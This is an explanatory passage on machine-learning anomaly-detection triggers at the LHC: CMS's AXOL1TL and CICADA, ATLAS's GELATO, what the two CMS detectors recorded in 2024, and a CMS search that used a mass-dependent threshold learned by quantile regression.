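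$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mu_i^2.$$

This score is the part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that depends on the means, without the factor of one half. Training pulls the codes of ordinary events towards zero, so a large score means that an event's code is unusually far from zero. The score is 2 if all eight means are 0.5, and 25 if one mean is 5 and the rest are 0. Like the Mahalanobis distance in the latent space, the encoder score can catch anomalies that the model reproduces well, but it misses those with ordinary codes.

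In 2025 CMS moved to a fifth version of AXOL1TL, which scores events by their squared reconstruction error. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, compares it with the fourth version on simulated signals. When both selected the same number of events per second, the fifth version kept a larger share of most of the signals tested. At its chosen threshold, it also kept more signal than a conventional trigger based on the total transverse momentum of the jets, while selecting fewer events overall.

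The fifth version also added a network that extracts features from the event. This network was trained with VICReg, which encourages similar features for different versions of the same event while keeping the features varied and preventing them from duplicating one another. Some or all of the improvement could come from these features, so the comparison doesn't show that reconstruction error is the better score. Running the fifth version with the old encoder score would separate the effects of the two changes.

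### CICADA: a small network that imitates an autoencoder

CICADA uses data from an earlier stage, before the trigger has identified jets or particles. Its input is the energy in 252 regions of the calorimeter, arranged in an 18 by 14 grid. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) describes how CICADA calculates a reconstruction error without reconstructing its input.

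Physicists train an ordinary convolutional autoencoder, the teacher, to reproduce the grid. The teacher's mean squared error $e$ is the anomaly score, but the teacher has about 300,000 parameters, too many for the trigger's chips. They then train a student network of about 10,000 parameters to predict the teacher's score directly from the grid. The student's target is $\log(32e)$, rounded to the chip's precision. With natural logarithms, errors of 1 and 100 become 3.5 and 8.1, a much narrower range for a small network to learn. The student takes about 80 nanoseconds per event.

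Random collisions almost always have low scores, so a student trained only on them would get almost no examples of high scores. Physicists therefore also train it on events they know the teacher scores highly. In an experiment on public CMS data, Gerlach and colleagues used simulated pairs of top quarks for this purpose. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, writes that neither detector uses a signal hypothesis at any stage. This is true of CICADA's teacher, but the choice of high-scoring examples can affect which unusual events the student scores accurately.

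The student can also fail on rare events where the teacher would succeed, even if it imitates the teacher well on ordinary ones. One experimental student, built entirely from simple logic gates, matched the teacher's scores reasonably well on random collisions but poorly on top-quark events. Gerlach and colleagues think it was trained on too few high-scoring examples.

### What the two triggers recorded

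In 2024 the two detectors selected more than four billion events, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). Almost 740 million of these, a little under a fifth, were not selected by any other first-stage algorithm. According to Vami, these extra events account for less than 1% of the first stage's total rate. CMS keeps only minimal information about many of the selected events. For AXOL1TL, it fully reconstructs only the events that pass the strictest threshold.

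To check that the scores have physical meaning, the collaboration looked at events with two muons and calculated the mass of the particle that could have produced each pair. The events that AXOL1TL selected showed clear peaks at the masses of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. Compared with random collisions, the selection favoured the rarer Z boson more strongly than the J/ψ. But the Z is also much heavier and gives its muons more energy. A score that simply rose with energy could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that AXOL1TL's scores reflect rarity.

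Both detectors tend to select busy events with many particles and a lot of energy, which resembles the complexity bias that Finke and colleagues found in jets. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges this and notes that conventional triggers already collect most such events. One existing trigger keeps every event whose total jet momentum exceeds a set limit, so the events that only the anomaly detectors selected fall below that limit. In principle, both the conventional triggers and the anomaly detectors could miss a new particle that produced a simple, quiet event.

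Using simulations, Gandrakota estimates that adding AXOL1TL at 1,000 events a second would let the first stage keep 46% more of one rare kind of Higgs boson decay. If the other algorithms kept 10% of these decays, for example, adding AXOL1TL would raise the share to 14.6%. The estimate covers only this decay, which physicists already knew how to simulate.

The rate of events passing the threshold is also sensitive to changes in the collider. If scores follow an exponential distribution and the threshold selects 1,000 events a second out of 40 million, a 10% rise in every score would increase the rate to about 2,600. The number of simultaneous collisions in each event changes during operation and can shift the scores, so CMS has to monitor the rates and retrain the models from time to time.

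### GELATO at ATLAS

ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, built an anomaly trigger called GELATO with a detector at each of its two trigger stages. Sugizaki (2025) describes both in *GELATO*. The first is a variational autoencoder that runs only its encoder, like the early versions of AXOL1TL. During training, another network learns to distinguish real inputs from reconstructed ones, which pushes the autoencoder to produce more realistic copies. The second detector is an ordinary autoencoder that uses reconstruction error to score the events that passed the first.

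The reconstruction error leaves out inputs that are zero, which removes one reason why simple events would get low scores. The second detector takes up to 16 objects, such as jets and muons, described by 47 numbers in total, and an event with fewer objects has zeros in the empty places. Suppose the model reproduces these zeros perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on every other number. Averaged over all 47 numbers, the error is 0.11 for an event with 10 non-zero inputs and 0.43 for one with 40. Averaged over only the non-zero inputs, it is 0.5 for both.

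Sources differ on when GELATO started. Sugizaki reports that the first stage began selecting events in mid-May 2025 and the second in mid-June, and a conference abstract also titled *GELATO* describes both as running that year. Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026) write at one point in *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* that ATLAS deployed GELATO for data taking in 2026. Later in the paper they mention the 2025 start and give 2026 as the planned date for full capacity, which probably explains the difference.

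In 2025 ATLAS deliberately ran GELATO at low rates, about 1 event a second at the first stage and 0.1 at the second. In a check in May 2025, the first stage flagged about 9,500 events a second, and ATLAS kept only a tiny fraction of them while testing the system. The target for the first stage is 500 events a second that no other trigger selects. For the second, Sugizaki and Giacalone give a target of 10 a second, while Gonski and colleagues give 20.

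Giacalone's review, prepared for a conference in May 2026, still lists the reduced rates as current. CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030. GELATO therefore had little time left to reach its targets, and neither it nor the CMS triggers are recording collisions now.

Even at full capacity, GELATO would lose much of any signal. In simulations, the first stage kept 5% to 70% of a signal's events, depending on the signal, and the second kept 3% to 30% of those that reached it. If each stage kept 20%, only 4% of the signal's events would remain. That might still be enough to notice a new process whose events would otherwise all be lost.

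### Why a high score is not a discovery

The highest-scoring event in one early period of GELATO data contained four jets, three electrons, a muon and some missing transverse momentum. This is unusual, but known particles can produce unusual events too, because the outcome of each collision is partly random and, with 40 million chances a second, very rare combinations of ordinary processes occur regularly. Physicists cannot tell from a single event which process produced it, so a high score marks an event for study. They can claim a new particle only if they find more such events than known processes can explain.

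CMS carried out this second step in a search, summarised by Vami, that used collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018 and so did not depend on the new triggers. Physicists looked for an unknown heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet with an unusual internal structure. The combined mass of the two jets should cluster around the mass of the heavy particle, while the number of ordinary jet pairs falls smoothly as their combined mass increases. One of the five methods was a variational autoencoder trained on the 100 highest-momentum particles in each jet, with the reconstruction error as the score.

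After scoring every event, the physicists kept the most anomalous 1% and looked for a bump in the masses. A single threshold would have distorted the mass distribution, because very heavy pairs of jets are rare in the training data and so tend to have large errors even when they are ordinary. For example, if there are 100,000 ordinary events near 2 TeV (trillion electronvolts, a unit of mass here) and 100 near 5 TeV, a threshold that keeps 0.5% of the lighter events and 20% of the heavier ones leaves 500 and 20. The ratio of lighter to heavier events falls from 1,000 to 25, although no new particle is present.

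The threshold for the autoencoder therefore varied with mass. A second network learned it by quantile regression, which usually works by minimising

$$\ell(s, t) = \begin{cases} 0.99\,(s - t) & \text{if } s > t, \\ 0.01\,(t - s) & \text{if } s \le t, \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is an event's score and $t$ is the threshold at that event's mass. Raising $t$ slightly lowers the loss by 0.99 units for each score above it and raises the loss by 0.01 units for each score below it. The two effects balance when exactly 1% of the scores lie above $t$. In the example, about 1,000 events would remain near 2 TeV and 1 near 5 TeV, so the ratio stays at 1,000. An event now has to be unusual for its mass.

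None of the five methods found an excess above 3 standard deviations. The largest for the autoencoder was 2.3, at a mass of 4.9 TeV, and the largest for any method was 2.9. If the smooth curve predicts 100 events in a mass range, random variation has a standard deviation of about 10, so 123 events would be an excess of 2.3 standard deviations. An excess at least that large occurs by chance about 1% of the time in any one range. Over 20 independent ranges, the probability of at least one is about 19%. Physicists normally require 5 standard deviations before they claim a discovery.

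A null result is informative only if the search could have detected a signal, so CMS added simulated signals to simulated background and repeated the whole analysis. Every method was more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal. The test signals all had jets with several branches, which are more complex than ordinary jets, so the autoencoder's bias towards flagging complex inputs probably helped it here.

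CMS also tested anomaly detection on real collisions by using it to look for a known particle, the top quark. The method found it without labels, at a significance of more than ten standard deviations. But this test used a classifier trained to separate two mixed samples of collisions, one richer in top quarks, rather than the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
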